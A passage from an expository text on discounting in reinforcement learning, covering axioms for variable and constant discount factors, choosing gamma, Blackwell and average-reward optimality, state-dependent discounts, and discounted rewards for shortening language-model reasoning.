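Try to fit these numbers with one fixed $\gamma$ and a reward for each action on each path. On both the middle and the high path, staying one step before leaving costs 10. A second step of delay costs $10\gamma$, because it postpones the same loss by one step, and a third costs $10\gamma^2$. Staying forever therefore costs $10/(1-\gamma)$ in all, which gives

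$$\text{middle forever} = 80 - \frac{10}{1-\gamma}, \qquad \text{high forever} = 70 - \frac{10}{1-\gamma}$$

The middle path is valued at 10 more than the high path for every $\gamma$, although it should be valued at 50 less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the middle path is valued at −20 and the high path at −30.

Rewards can match the utilities once each path has its own discount. With a discount of 0.875 for staying on the middle path, staying subtracts a total of 10/0.125 = 80, which leaves 0. With a discount of 0.5 for staying on the high path, it subtracts 10/0.5 = 20, which leaves 50. The middle columns below give a full set of rewards and discounts that reproduces the utilities.

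| Action | Reward $R$ | Discount $\Gamma$ | Reward in the optimizing MDP, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: stay | 10 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Middle: jump to low | −10 | 0.9 | −10 |
| Middle: stay | 0 | 0.875 | −2 |
| High: jump to middle | −2 | 0.9 | −2 |
| High: stay | 25 | 0.5 | −3 |

The last column belongs to what Pitis calls the optimizing MDP, an ordinary Markov decision process with a fixed discount factor that has the same best policy. Write $U^*$ for the utility of acting in the best way from then on. For any $\gamma$ below 1, the designer sets

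$$R_\gamma(s,a) = U^*(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[U^*(s')\big]$$

With these rewards, $U^*$ satisfies the Bellman equation for $\gamma$, so the best policy and its value are correct. On the cliff, the agent jumps down as fast as it can and gets 100, 80 or 70, depending on where it starts.

The optimizing MDP can rank suboptimal policies in the wrong order. Suppose an agent on the high path has not yet discovered that it can jump from the middle path to the low one. In the optimizing MDP, staying high is worth −30, while jumping to the middle and staying there is worth −2 + 0.9 × (−20) = −20, so the agent jumps. The jump lowers its true utility from 50 to −2. With only three paths, the agent would soon find the low one. In a large problem, it may never find the best policy, and its behavior then depends on how the MDP ranks the others.

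Because the same construction gives an optimizing MDP for every $\gamma$, an observer watching an agent that always acts optimally cannot infer its discount factor, or even whether it has a constant one.

The axioms cover preferences between prospects that start in different states, such as the high path and the middle path, but an agent only ever chooses between prospects that start in its current state. Pitis acknowledges this weakness and answers that a designer, who can set the agent's internal state, does face something like a choice between different starting states.

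The cliff example still holds without that answer. By the utilities above, an agent on the high path would accept a one-half chance of being stuck there forever in place of a certain one-step delay before leaving, because 60 lies halfway between 70 and 50. On the middle path, it would accept a chance of one eighth. With a fixed $\gamma$, the chance would be $1-\gamma$ on both paths.

### Discounts above 1

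None of the axioms so far limits the size of $\Gamma$. Pitis adds one that limits it indirectly. It requires that, as $n$ grows, the value of following one policy for $n$ steps and then switching to another approach the value of following the first policy forever. The weight on the distant future must therefore shrink toward zero, but the discount at a single step can still exceed 1.

To show this, Pitis changes the high path so that an agent trying to stay on it trips half the time and slides to the middle path, from which the best walk is worth 80. The discount for staying high becomes 1.2. The utility $x$ of trying to stay high then satisfies

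$$x = 25 + 1.2\,(0.5x + 0.5 \times 80)$$

so $x = 182.5$. Along a walk that never trips, the discounted rewards would grow without limit, but such a walk has probability zero. On average, each further step on the high path counts for 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 times as much as the one before.

*Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1983) derived nearly the same equation for consumption over time, but its discount must always stay below 1. Pitis attributes the difference to Epstein's requirement that the agent assign a bounded utility to every conceivable sequence. If an action with a discount above 1 could be repeated any number of times before a given future, the utility of that future would grow without limit. Pitis argues that an agent need not value sequences that cannot occur, just as a chess program need not evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn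 move forever.

The reply is logically fair, but it makes the preferences fragile. If the agent's footing improves and it stays on the path 80 per cent of the time, the value of trying to stay rises from 182.5 to 1,105. Above about 83 per cent, the value is infinite and the agent can no longer compare plans. Epstein's agent could use the same preferences in any environment, but a designer who uses a discount above 1 has to know that the environment will keep ending the dangerous sequences early.

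### Which axiom makes the discount constant

Pitis offers no axiom that would make the variable discount constant. Other researchers add one, and in each case it concerns how different parts of a sequence relate to one another.

The oldest result is about consumption streams that involve no chance. *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (Koopmans, 1960) showed that a few simple postulates imply impatience for at least some broad classes of streams. The original analysis had technical faults, such as applying the axioms to every conceivable stream, which unintentionally forced utility to be bounded. *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) corrected the analysis and isolated its two intuitive axioms.

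The first is stationarity, which means that an agent that prefers one stream to another still prefers it when the same day of consumption is added to the start of both and everything else moves back a day. Stationarity differs from dynamic consistency because the agent makes both comparisons today, whereas dynamic consistency compares today's ranking with tomorrow's. The hyperbolic agent that discounts by date, for example, keeps its plans although its preferences are not stationary. Asheim, Banerjee and Mitra (2020) point out in *How stationarity contradicts intergenerational equity* that non-stationary preferences lead to inconsistency if they are also time-invariant, meaning that the agent applies the same ranking at every date. Pitis's Markov preference includes this invariance, so dynamic consistency can replace stationarity as an assumption in that framework.

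The second axiom, initial-tradeoff independence, requires that a choice about the first two days not depend on what comes later. A variable discount violates it. Suppose one way of spending the two days is worth 10 and multiplies the value of everything afterwards by 0.5, while another is worth nothing and multiplies it by 0.8. If the future is worth 20, the first way is better, with a total value of 20 against 16. If the future is worth 100, the second is better, with 80 against 60. The discounted sum with a constant factor is the only way of aggregating rewards that satisfies this axiom together with stationarity and some technical conditions.

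Epstein's axiom for constant discounting applies the same idea to gambles. Preferences between gambles over the first two periods must not depend on consumption in later periods. The axiom has to cover two periods because the discount could still vary with consumption if it covered only the first.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) returns to reinforcement learning with a simpler set-up than Pitis's. The agent ranks lotteries over finite trajectories, which are sequences of transitions between states. The paper adds one axiom, memorylessness, to von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. Memorylessness requires the agent to rank possible futures the same way whatever trajectory led up to them. The four-step argument above then gives each transition a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows.

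To recover a plain sum of rewards they need a stronger axiom, additivity. It lets the past in *one branch* of a lottery change without affecting the ranking, even if the other branches differ. Take a future $F$ and a coin toss. The agent is indifferent between "$F$ on heads, nothing on tails" and "nothing on heads, $F$ on tails". By additivity it stays indifferent when a transition $t$, with reward $r$ and multiplier $m$, goes in front of the heads branch in both:

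$$\tfrac12\big(r + m\,u(F)\big) + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12\, r + \tfrac12\, u(F)$$

This gives $m = 1$ whenever $u(F)$ is not zero, so additivity keeps the discount constant only because there is no discounting. In this framework, a $\gamma$ of 0.99 enters only as a 1 per cent chance, at every step, that the run ends. This is the survival reading of discounting, in which impatience is a property of the environment.

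### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies the conditions under which the hypothesis holds.

Their agent ranks lotteries over finite histories of observations and actions. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already make the hypothesis true in a trivial sense, because a designer can define the reward for each step as the change in the utility of the whole history so far. But computing that reward may require a complete memory. For a reward that depends only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Take any lotteries $A$ and $B$ and any transition $t$, and let $p = 1/(1+\gamma(t))$.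 The agent must be indifferent between these two:

$$\text{(1)}\;\; t \cdot A \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } B \qquad\quad \text{(2)}\;\; t \cdot B \text{ with probability } p, \text{ otherwise } A$$

Here $t \cdot A$ means that $t$ happens first and $A$ follows.

The case $\gamma = 1$ is the easiest to interpret. A fair coin decides between a good history $A$ and a bad history $B$, and one of them has to start with an hour's wait. The agent must be indifferent to which one, because it faces the wait with probability one half in either case, and with $\gamma = 1$ a delay doesn't change the value of what follows.

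With $\gamma = 0.5$, the wait halves the value of what follows, so at even odds the agent would rather delay the bad history than the good one. The axiom compensates by making the delayed history more likely, with $p = 2/3$. Suppose $A$ is worth 90, $B$ is worth 30 and the wait itself is worth −10. Then $t \cdot A$ is worth −10 + 45 = 35 and $t \cdot B$ is worth −10 + 15 = 5. The first lottery gives $t \cdot A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise, so it is worth (2 × 35 + 30)/3. The second gives $t \cdot B$ with probability $p$ and $A$ otherwise, so it is worth (2 × 5 + 90)/3. Both are worth about 33.3.

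The main theorem is that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 with

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h)$$

for every history $h$, where the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher average $u$. One direction takes a few lines. Give the empty history a utility of 0, define $r(t)$ as the utility of $t$ alone, and put $h$ for $A$ and the empty history for $B$ in the axiom. Setting the average utilities of the two lotteries equal and multiplying by $1+\gamma(t)$ gives the equation. Bowling and colleagues also provide a formalisation of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

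The result lets us find the discount from preferences by comparing the value of going through a transition twice with the value of going through it once. If once is worth 10 and twice is worth 19, the second time adds 9, so $\gamma(t)$ is 9/10, or 0.9.

Bowling and colleagues prove that their axiom covers both of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's. It is equivalent to memorylessness if $\gamma(t)$ may be any positive number, and to additivity if $\gamma(t)$ is always 1. Their upper limit of 1 on $\gamma(t)$ is therefore written into the axiom and does not follow from consistency alone. Likewise, to get a constant discount, the designer has to state the axiom with the same $\gamma$ for every transition.

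| Work | What the agent ranks | Discount before the extra axiom | What makes it constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmans, as restated by Bleichrodt and colleagues | Certain streams of consumption | May vary with consumption | Initial-tradeoff independence |
| Epstein | Lotteries over streams | Varies with consumption, below 1 | Gambles over two periods do not depend on later consumption |
| Pitis | Lotteries over prospects | Varies with state and action, may exceed 1 | No axiom offered |
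| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over trajectories | Varies with transition, may exceed 1 | Additivity, which sets it to 1 |
| Bowling and colleagues | Lotteries over histories | Varies with transition, from 0 to 1 | The same $\gamma$ for every transition |

### How far the past may count

Pitis presents the variable discount as a claim about rationality. It is well supported that rationality does not require a constant $\gamma$, since the agent on the cliff keeps all its plans without one. But Pitis also claims that a rational agent's values must have the form of reward plus discounted future value. That depends on the remaining assumptions, and Markov preference is the first to question.

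People's preferences often depend on what has already happened. Someone used to a high income may rank the same two jobs differently from someone who is not. Such preferences can still be dynamically consistent if the state includes the relevant past. Pitis builds such a state by grouping all histories that end in the same place and leave the agent with the same preferences about what to do next. The number of groups may be infinite.

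Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, develops the idea for problems with a last step. Haskell's agent may rank continuations differently after different histories, but it always agrees with its later self about what to do after each history. Under some further conditions, Haskell derives the smallest memory that the agent must add to its physical state for backward planning to work. Some objectives require this kind of added memory. Pitis (2023) proves this for combinations of goals with different discount rates in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*.

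Extra memory can also make a fixed discount factor work. If the state in the cliff example includes the product of the discounts so far, the designer can multiply each reward by that product and have the agent add up the results, which is the same as using $\gamma = 1$. So the example rules out a fixed $\gamma$ only if rewards depend on nothing but the agent's position and action.

### Hammond's argument for independence and Machina's reply

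Independence is the most disputed of the four original axioms, and some reasonable-looking objectives violate it. One is CVaR, which averages only the worst outcomes. Another is an objective with a limit on average harm. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained objectives like this conflict with the axiom.

Suppose a delivery agent maximises its average pay while keeping average damage at or below 1. The careful route brings 4 in pay and causes 1 in damage. The fast route brings 10 in pay and causes 2 in damage. The agent prefers the careful route because the fast one exceeds the damage limit.

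Now suppose a coin toss comes first. On heads the customer cancels, with no pay and no damage, and on tails the agent chooses a route.

| Plan | Average pay | Average damage |
|---|---|---|
| On tails, take the careful route | 2 | 0.5 |
| On tails, take the fast route | 5 | 1 |

Both plans respect the limit, so the agent plans to take the fast route. Mixing each route with the same chance of a cancellation has reversed its preference, which violates independence. The coin then lands tails. If the agent ignores the cancellation that did not happen, it faces the original choice and takes the careful route, abandoning the plan it had made for this result.

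Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, turns cases like this into a general argument. Hammond represents a decision as a tree with points where either the agent or chance determines what happens next. The agent must behave in any part of the tree as it would if that part were the whole tree, and only the consequences may matter, not how the tree arranges the choices that lead to them. Any agent that violates independence can face a tree like the courier's, in which its later choice conflicts with its plan. An agent that meets both requirements must therefore satisfy independence, and if its behaviour also varies continuously with the probabilities, it must maximise expected utility. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the position in terms of avoiding regrets that the agent could have foreseen.

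Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, accepts that the conflict arises but rejects the assumption that the agent ignores what might have happened. A risk the agent has already borne may still affect its preferences, much as yesterday's dinner may affect what someone wants for lunch. On this view, the agent should evaluate its options after the toss by the preferences it had before the toss, still taking into account the chance of a cancellation. The courier then takes the fast route as planned, so it is dynamically consistent even though it violates independence.

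The better answer for the courier depends on what the limit is for. If it applies to a fleet of a thousand couriers, about five hundred will have their jobs cancelled and cause no damage. The other five hundred can then each cause damage of 2 without the fleet exceeding its limit, so Machina's courier is right. If the limit protects the people along one courier's route, they gain nothing from a cancellation that didn't happen, so Hammond's requirement looks more sensible.

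Machina's solution also has a practical drawback. The agent has to remember what could have happened as well as what did, and someone has to decide where the record begins. Two identical couriers at the same junction would choose different routes if one was switched on before the toss and the other after it. The hyperbolic agent that discounts by date has the same problem, because its choices depend on when its clock starts. Haskell's memory holds less, because it records only the states and consumption that actually occurred.

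Hammond's conclusion also assumes that an agent judges a plan only by the overall probabilities of its outcomes, and an agent can give up this premise instead. The courier could apply the damage limit separately at every point where it chooses. Before the toss it would already rule out the fast route, because that route exceeds the limit once the coin has landed tails. It plans the careful route and takes it, so it is consistent without any memory of the toss. Its average pay is 2, whereas a plan within the original limit would have earned 5. Haskell's framework allows rules of this general kind, in which the agent evaluates the chance outcomes at each step by something other than their average. The drawback is that two plans with the same probabilities of the same final outcomes can have different values, depending on when the agent learns the results of chance events.

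## Setting the discount factor

A designer using exponential discounting still has to choose $\gamma$. The consistency tests cannot be used to choose it, because an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ keeps its plans as reliably as one with $\gamma = 0.999$. The two agents may make very different plans, though, because $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count.

### Converting the factor into steps

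The weights 1, $\gamma$, $\gamma^2$ and so on add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the agent's horizon. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the horizon is 100 steps, so a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100. Rewards beyond the horizon still count, with about 37 per cent of the total weight. The half-life, $\ln 0.5 / \ln \gamma$, is the number of steps for a reward's weight to halve.

| $\gamma$ | Horizon | Half-life | Steps that hold 99% of the weight | Value now of 10 after 300 steps |
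|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 0.49 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 7.4 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 46,050 | 9.7 |

An agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ prefers a reward of 1 now to a reward of 10 after 300 steps, but an agent with $\gamma = 0.999$ prefers to wait. The preference switches at about $\gamma = 0.9924$. A change of 0.001 in $\gamma$ can therefore change the agent's choice, since the later reward has a discounted value of 0.90 at $\gamma = 0.992$ and 1.22 at $\gamma = 0.993$.

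An agent that acts more often needs a $\gamma$ closer to 1. A robot that acts once a second with $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, has a horizon of 100 seconds. If its engineers speed it up to ten actions a second without changing $\gamma$, the horizon shrinks to 10 seconds. To keep the same preferences, they must use the tenth root, $0.99^{0.1}$, or about 0.999. They must also cut any reward that arrives at every step to about a tenth. Otherwise these rewards, now ten times as frequent, would count for too much against one-off rewards such as reaching a destination.

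### Preference, survival and training

*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) distinguishes discounting that is part of the task from discounting that a designer adds to make an algorithm work.

A real preference for sooner rewards is part of the task definition. Money is the clearest case, because an interest rate of $i$ per step corresponds to $\gamma = 1/(1+i)$. At 5 per cent a year, an agent that acts once a day should have a $\gamma$ of about 0.99987. Interest cannot justify a $\gamma$ of 0.99 for an agent that acts every second, since a payment would then be worth half as much if it arrived 69 seconds later.

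The chance that the task ends, which $\gamma$ encodes under the survival reading described earlier, is also part of the task. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a constant $\gamma$ may be inaccurate if the risk depends on the state or the action. A robot with a constant $\gamma$ has no reason to drive carefully in order to last longer, because its chance of survival is the same on every road. The designer can solve this by modeling breakdowns as events in the environment whose probability depends on the agent's actions.

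Another reason to lower $\gamma$ is to make training more stable. An agent usually learns values by bootstrapping, which means moving its estimate for a state towards the reward it received plus $\gamma$ times its estimate for the next state. Any error in the next state's estimate passes back, multiplied by $\gamma$. If the agent keeps a full table of values and knows the environment, each sweep through the table multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. Cutting the error to a hundredth takes at most 459 sweeps with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 4,603 with $\gamma = 0.999$. This guarantee does not hold with $\gamma = 1$. A smaller $\gamma$ also makes estimates from sampled experience less noisy, because they depend on fewer future steps.

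If a task has both a time preference and a risk of ending, the designer multiplies the time-preference factor by the probability of continuing at each step to get the intended $\gamma$. The designer may then need a smaller $\gamma$ for training. Many deep learning agents use 0.99 or 0.995, and it is unclear whether these values reflect the intended objective or the limits of the algorithm.

### A consistent policy for the wrong objective

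*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent repeatedly faces the same choice. It can go left for an immediate reward of 1, or right for a reward of 2 after five steps. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the later reward is worth $2 \times 0.8^5$, or about 0.66, so the agent goes left. It would go right if $\gamma$ were above about 0.87.

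Suppose the designer cares about the long-run total and chose a discount factor of 0.8 only to speed up training. If both routes take the same time to lead back to the choice, the agent earns half the reward it could for as long as it runs. It never reverses a preference or abandons a plan, so a test for dynamic inconsistency would not detect the problem.

Dewanto and Gallagher report a bound, due to Petrik and Scherrer, that limits the loss. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, training with $\gamma$ when the designer intends a larger $\gamma^*$ costs at most

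$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma^*} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right) r_{\max}$$

Training with a lower discount factor than intended reduces the value of the optimal policy by at most the total discount weight that training leaves out, multiplied by the largest possible reward. If the intended factor is 0.999, the training factor is 0.99 and the largest reward is 1, this bound is 900 out of a possible 1,000, so it guarantees very little.

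Moving $\gamma$ closer to the intended value does not always help either. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, construct a problem that includes these two options:

| Option | $\gamma = 0.1$ | $\gamma = 0.375$ | $\gamma = 0.75$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 now | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 after one step, then −8 a step later | 0.52 | 1.125 | 0 | −1.08 |

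If the designer intends $\gamma = 0.9$, training with 0.1 happens to give the right choice, but training with 0.375 gives the wrong one. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the best policy can switch back and forth like this any number of times, at any values of $\gamma$. So if a designer raises $\gamma$ a little and the agent's behaviour stays the same, a further increase could still change it.

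### Discounting as regularisation

There is still a good reason to train with a smaller $\gamma$. An agent with little data can fit its value estimates to noise, and a long horizon lets the errors build up. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that for several bootstrapping methods, lowering $\gamma$ is equivalent to adding an explicit regularisation term, which discourages fitting the data too closely, to the quantity that training minimises. In the paper's experiments, how well this worked depended strongly on the amount of data, how the data covered the problem, and how quickly the environment mixes, meaning how soon the starting point stops mattering.

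The survival reading of $\gamma$ helps explain the side effects. An agent that trains with 0.99 instead of the intended 0.999 behaves as if it used 0.999 but believed that the world had a 0.9 per cent chance of ending at every step, because 0.999 × 0.991 is about 0.99. This implied chance is the same everywhere, even in parts of the environment where the agent has plenty of data. *AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites Rathnam and colleagues (2024) as showing that lowering $\gamma$ everywhere can act as an uneven prior belief about how the environment moves from state to state.

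Dewanto and Gallagher illustrate the trade-off with an agent that learns to navigate a small grid. With $\gamma$ below about 0.83, the agent settled on a worse policy. With $\gamma$ well above that, it found the best policy but learned more slowly. The practical answer is to train with several values of $\gamma$ and score each policy by the *intended* objective. Scoring with the training $\gamma$ would miss the problem, because the agent in the left-or-right example already does as well as possible by that measure.

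### Average reward in tasks that never end

Some tasks, such as managing a warehouse's stock or cooling a data centre, have no natural end, and designers often have no reason to favour this hour's reward over next month's. Naik and colleagues argue that designers should drop $\gamma$ for these tasks and maximise the average reward per step. The agent in the left-or-right example then goes right, and nobody has to guess a suitable discount factor.

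Their main argument concerns agents whose neural network cannot represent every policy. Suppose an agent alternates between rooms A and B, and its network cannot tell them apart. The left lever pays 3 in A and nothing in B, while the right lever pays nothing in A and 3.1 in B. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Value from A | Value from B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
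| Always left | 15.8 | 14.2 | 1.50 |
| Always right | 14.7 | 16.3 | 1.55 |

An optimal policy is usually defined as one that achieves the highest value in every state. An agent that could tell the rooms apart would meet this definition by pulling left in A and right in B. With the limited network, neither policy is best in both rooms, so someone has to decide how much each room counts.

The example also shows that a *designer* who uses exponential discounting may still switch policies. A designer would pick "always left" for an agent that starts in A, but would pick "always right" if choosing again once the agent had reached B. This is not a preference reversal, because "left now, right afterwards", which the network cannot carry out, already ranks above both policies in A.

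We can weight the rooms by how often the policy visits them, here half the time each. The values then average 15.0 for always left and 15.5 for always right, ten times the average rewards. If the agent's state already follows its long-run frequencies, the expected reward is the same at every later step. For any $\gamma$, the discounted sum is then the average reward multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policy has the higher value.

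The other obvious way is to weight states by how likely the agent is to start in them. This gives an ordinary optimisation problem, and Dewanto and Gallagher describe training methods that use it, so the title of Naik and colleagues' paper, "Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem", claims too much. Their underlying objection is that starting states deserve no special weight in a task that never ends. That is convincing for an agent running a data centre, but not for an investor, who cares more about the near future than the distant one.

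Average reward has the opposite weakness of ignoring everything that happens in any finite period. A policy that wastes its first million steps scores the same as one that does not. In the gym example, every policy has an average reward of 0 because nothing happens after the end. Dewanto and Gallagher suggest adding a step that sends the agent back to the start. Buying, exercising and enjoying the benefits then earns a reward of 13 in four steps, or 3.25 per step. But the repetition changes the objective, because a plan that earned only 8 in two steps would now score higher, at 4 per step.

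### Policies that are best for every factor near 1

Blackwell optimality avoids this weakness without fixing a value of $\gamma$. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it has the highest discounted value for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1. Such a policy also has the highest average reward. Blackwell optimality also takes earlier rewards into account when choosing among policies that tie on the average.

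David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has a policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. The value of a fixed policy, as a function of $\gamma$, is a ratio of two polynomials, so the values of two policies either are equal for every $\gamma$ or cross finitely many times. Since there are finitely many policies, there is a last crossing below 1, and the ranking stays fixed beyond it.

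A designer could therefore train with any $\gamma$ above the last crossing, but first has to know where it is. Grand-Clément and Petrik define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the point above which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal, and derive a general upper bound for it. For a problem with two states, probabilities and rewards in tenths, and rewards of at most 1, the bound guarantees that an optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal only if $\gamma$ is within about $4 \times 10^{-23}$ of 1, so close that standard computer arithmetic would round it to 1.

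The true threshold is often much lower, but not always. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) improves the general bounds, but also cites problems involving chance in which the necessary horizon grows roughly as $2^{n/3}$, where $n$ is the number of states. With 60 states, that is about a million steps. A shorter horizon can be enough if the agent only needs to get the average reward right. In problems without chance, a horizon of $8Wn^3$ is enough for this, where $W$ is the largest reward, measured in whole units.

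An agent that has to learn the rewards may also be unable to confirm which policy is best. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (Boone and Tuynman, 2025) describes two policies, one with a long-run average of 2 and the other with an average of $2 + \theta$, where $\theta$ is unknown. The first earns more at the start, so it is better if $\theta$ is exactly 0 but worse if $\theta$ is even slightly positive. No finite amount of data can show that $\theta$ is exactly 0. Boone and Tuynman give an algorithm whose chance of recommending a wrong policy shrinks to zero, but they prove that a learner can stop at some point and certify its answer only if exactly one policy satisfies the Bellman equations for both the average reward and the earlier gains.

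In practice, designers often set $\gamma$ close to 1. According to *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025), this succeeds particularly when the best action is clearly better than the others. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested five well-known algorithms on 21 continuing tasks adapted from robot simulations and Atari games. All the algorithms did poorly when $\gamma$ was large or when the same constant was added to every reward.

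Performance may fall as $\gamma$ approaches 1 because the average reward inflates the value of every state. When $\gamma = 0.999$, an average reward of 5 adds 5,000 to each value, while the differences that matter for choosing an action may be only a few units. Reward centering, which Naik and others proposed in 2024, subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. It improved all the algorithms that Wan and colleagues tried. Performance still fell as $\gamma$ approached 1, though much less sharply, so they recommend continuing to tune $\gamma$.

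Methods that maximise average reward directly are less developed, and *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) notes that there are few deep learning algorithms for average reward. However, *EVAL* (2025) cites studies in which average-reward methods beat discounted ones on simulated robot control.

### A factor that depends on the state

A designer can also let the discount factor depend on the transition, as in the framework Martha White proposed in 2017. Pitis's axioms offer a justification for such discounts. A discount of 0 on a transition removes all later rewards from the calculation, so one formula can cover both tasks that end and tasks that do not.

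AdaGamma, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains a small neural network to set a discount between 0.9 and 0.999 for each state. The network learns by making a one-step estimate, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, match a return over five steps. That return uses a separate reference discount that the network cannot directly change. If the network were trained to reduce the gap between the one-step estimate and the value of the current state, it could shrink the gap by lowering the discount, which gives the unreliable later estimate less weight. In a test of that alternative on a navigation task, the discount fell to about 0.911 in nearly every state. With AdaGamma's training, the discount averaged about 0.971 and varied roughly 15 times as much between states.

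Wang and colleagues added the method to two standard algorithms, SAC and PPO, and ran each version five times. The table gives average total rewards and standard deviations on two simulated walking tasks.

| Task and algorithm | Fixed $\gamma = 0.99$ | AdaGamma |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 5,371 ± 11 | 6,908 ± 22 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 412 ± 40 | 477 ± 51 |
| Ant, SAC | 3,101 ± 748 | 4,130 ± 1,155 |
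| Ant, PPO | 990 ± 114 | 1,172 ± 190 |

Only the first gain is large compared with the variation between runs. A fixed discount equal to AdaGamma's learned average did worse than AdaGamma, so a better overall discount does not fully explain the gain. Wang and colleagues also ran a four-week trial of coupon recommendations with about a million users of JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company. AdaGamma brought in more orders per user than ordinary SAC, with almost the same spending on coupons.

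These results support a variable discount factor as a training aid, but they do not show that it describes what anyone wants. Once training is over and the discount factors are fixed, the agent has a Bellman equation and its objective is consistent, but that objective may differ from the designer's. A loss beyond ten states with a discount factor of 0.9 counts for 35 per cent of its size, against 99 per cent if the factor is 0.999. The agent can therefore make a future accident count for less by approaching it through states with low discount factors.

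### Discounting when training language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In one common form of training, the model reasons at length, gives an answer, and receives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Without discounting, its expected return is its probability of being correct. A correct answer after 10,000 tokens earns the same return as one after 100, so this objective does not reward finishing sooner.

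Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by $\gamma$ once for every token of reasoning. If $p$ is the chance of success and $L$ the average length of a successful attempt, the expected return for $\gamma$ near 1 is approximately

$$p\,\big(1 - (1-\gamma)(L-1)\big)$$

Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy, which is one that is optimal for every $\gamma$ close enough to 1, has the highest accuracy available to the model and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful attempts.

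With a smaller $\gamma$, the model trades accuracy for speed. Suppose it is right 95 per cent of the time with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and 90 per cent of the time with 500. At $\gamma = 0.99999$, the expected discounted reward is 0.93 for the longer method and 0.90 for the shorter. At $\gamma = 0.9999$, the values are 0.78 and 0.86, so training favours the less accurate method. Ayoub and colleagues therefore lower $\gamma$ only as far as they can without reducing training accuracy.

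They tested the method on mathematics problems with four open models. These are some of the results:

| Model and test | Accuracy, undiscounted | Accuracy, discounted | Tokens, undiscounted | Tokens, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06% | 91.07% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48% | 24.75% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.00% | 61.00% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91% | 35.67% | 1,060 | 708 |

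The answers became much shorter, and accuracy mostly stayed about the same. However, when Ayoub and colleagues discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes left out required formatting or dropped zeros from long numbers.

The method relies on rewards that are never negative. If a wrong answer brought −1, discounting would encourage a model to keep writing when it was likely to fail. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a thousand more tokens would reduce the penalty to 0.37.

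For an agent that works over many turns, such as one that repeatedly runs code and reads the results, the designer must also decide what counts as a step. In a task of 20 turns with 500 tokens each, discounting by 0.9999 per token leaves 37 per cent of the final reward, or 14 per cent if the agent uses twice as many tokens in every turn. Discounting by 0.99 per turn leaves 82 per cent in both cases, so it encourages the agent to use fewer turns but not to think less in each. If the designer sets $\gamma$ to 0 between turns, training scores each turn only by its own reward, and the agent gains nothing from setting up a later success unless that reward includes a forecast of what the turn will lead to.

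## Using the maximum, minimum or average instead of a sum

A sum is the wrong measure for some tasks. A chemist who uses an agent to search for drugs needs one excellent molecule, so only the highest reward matters. The capacity of a route through a computer network is limited by the link with the least capacity, so the lowest reward matters. An investor may care about the average gain and how much the gains fluctuate.

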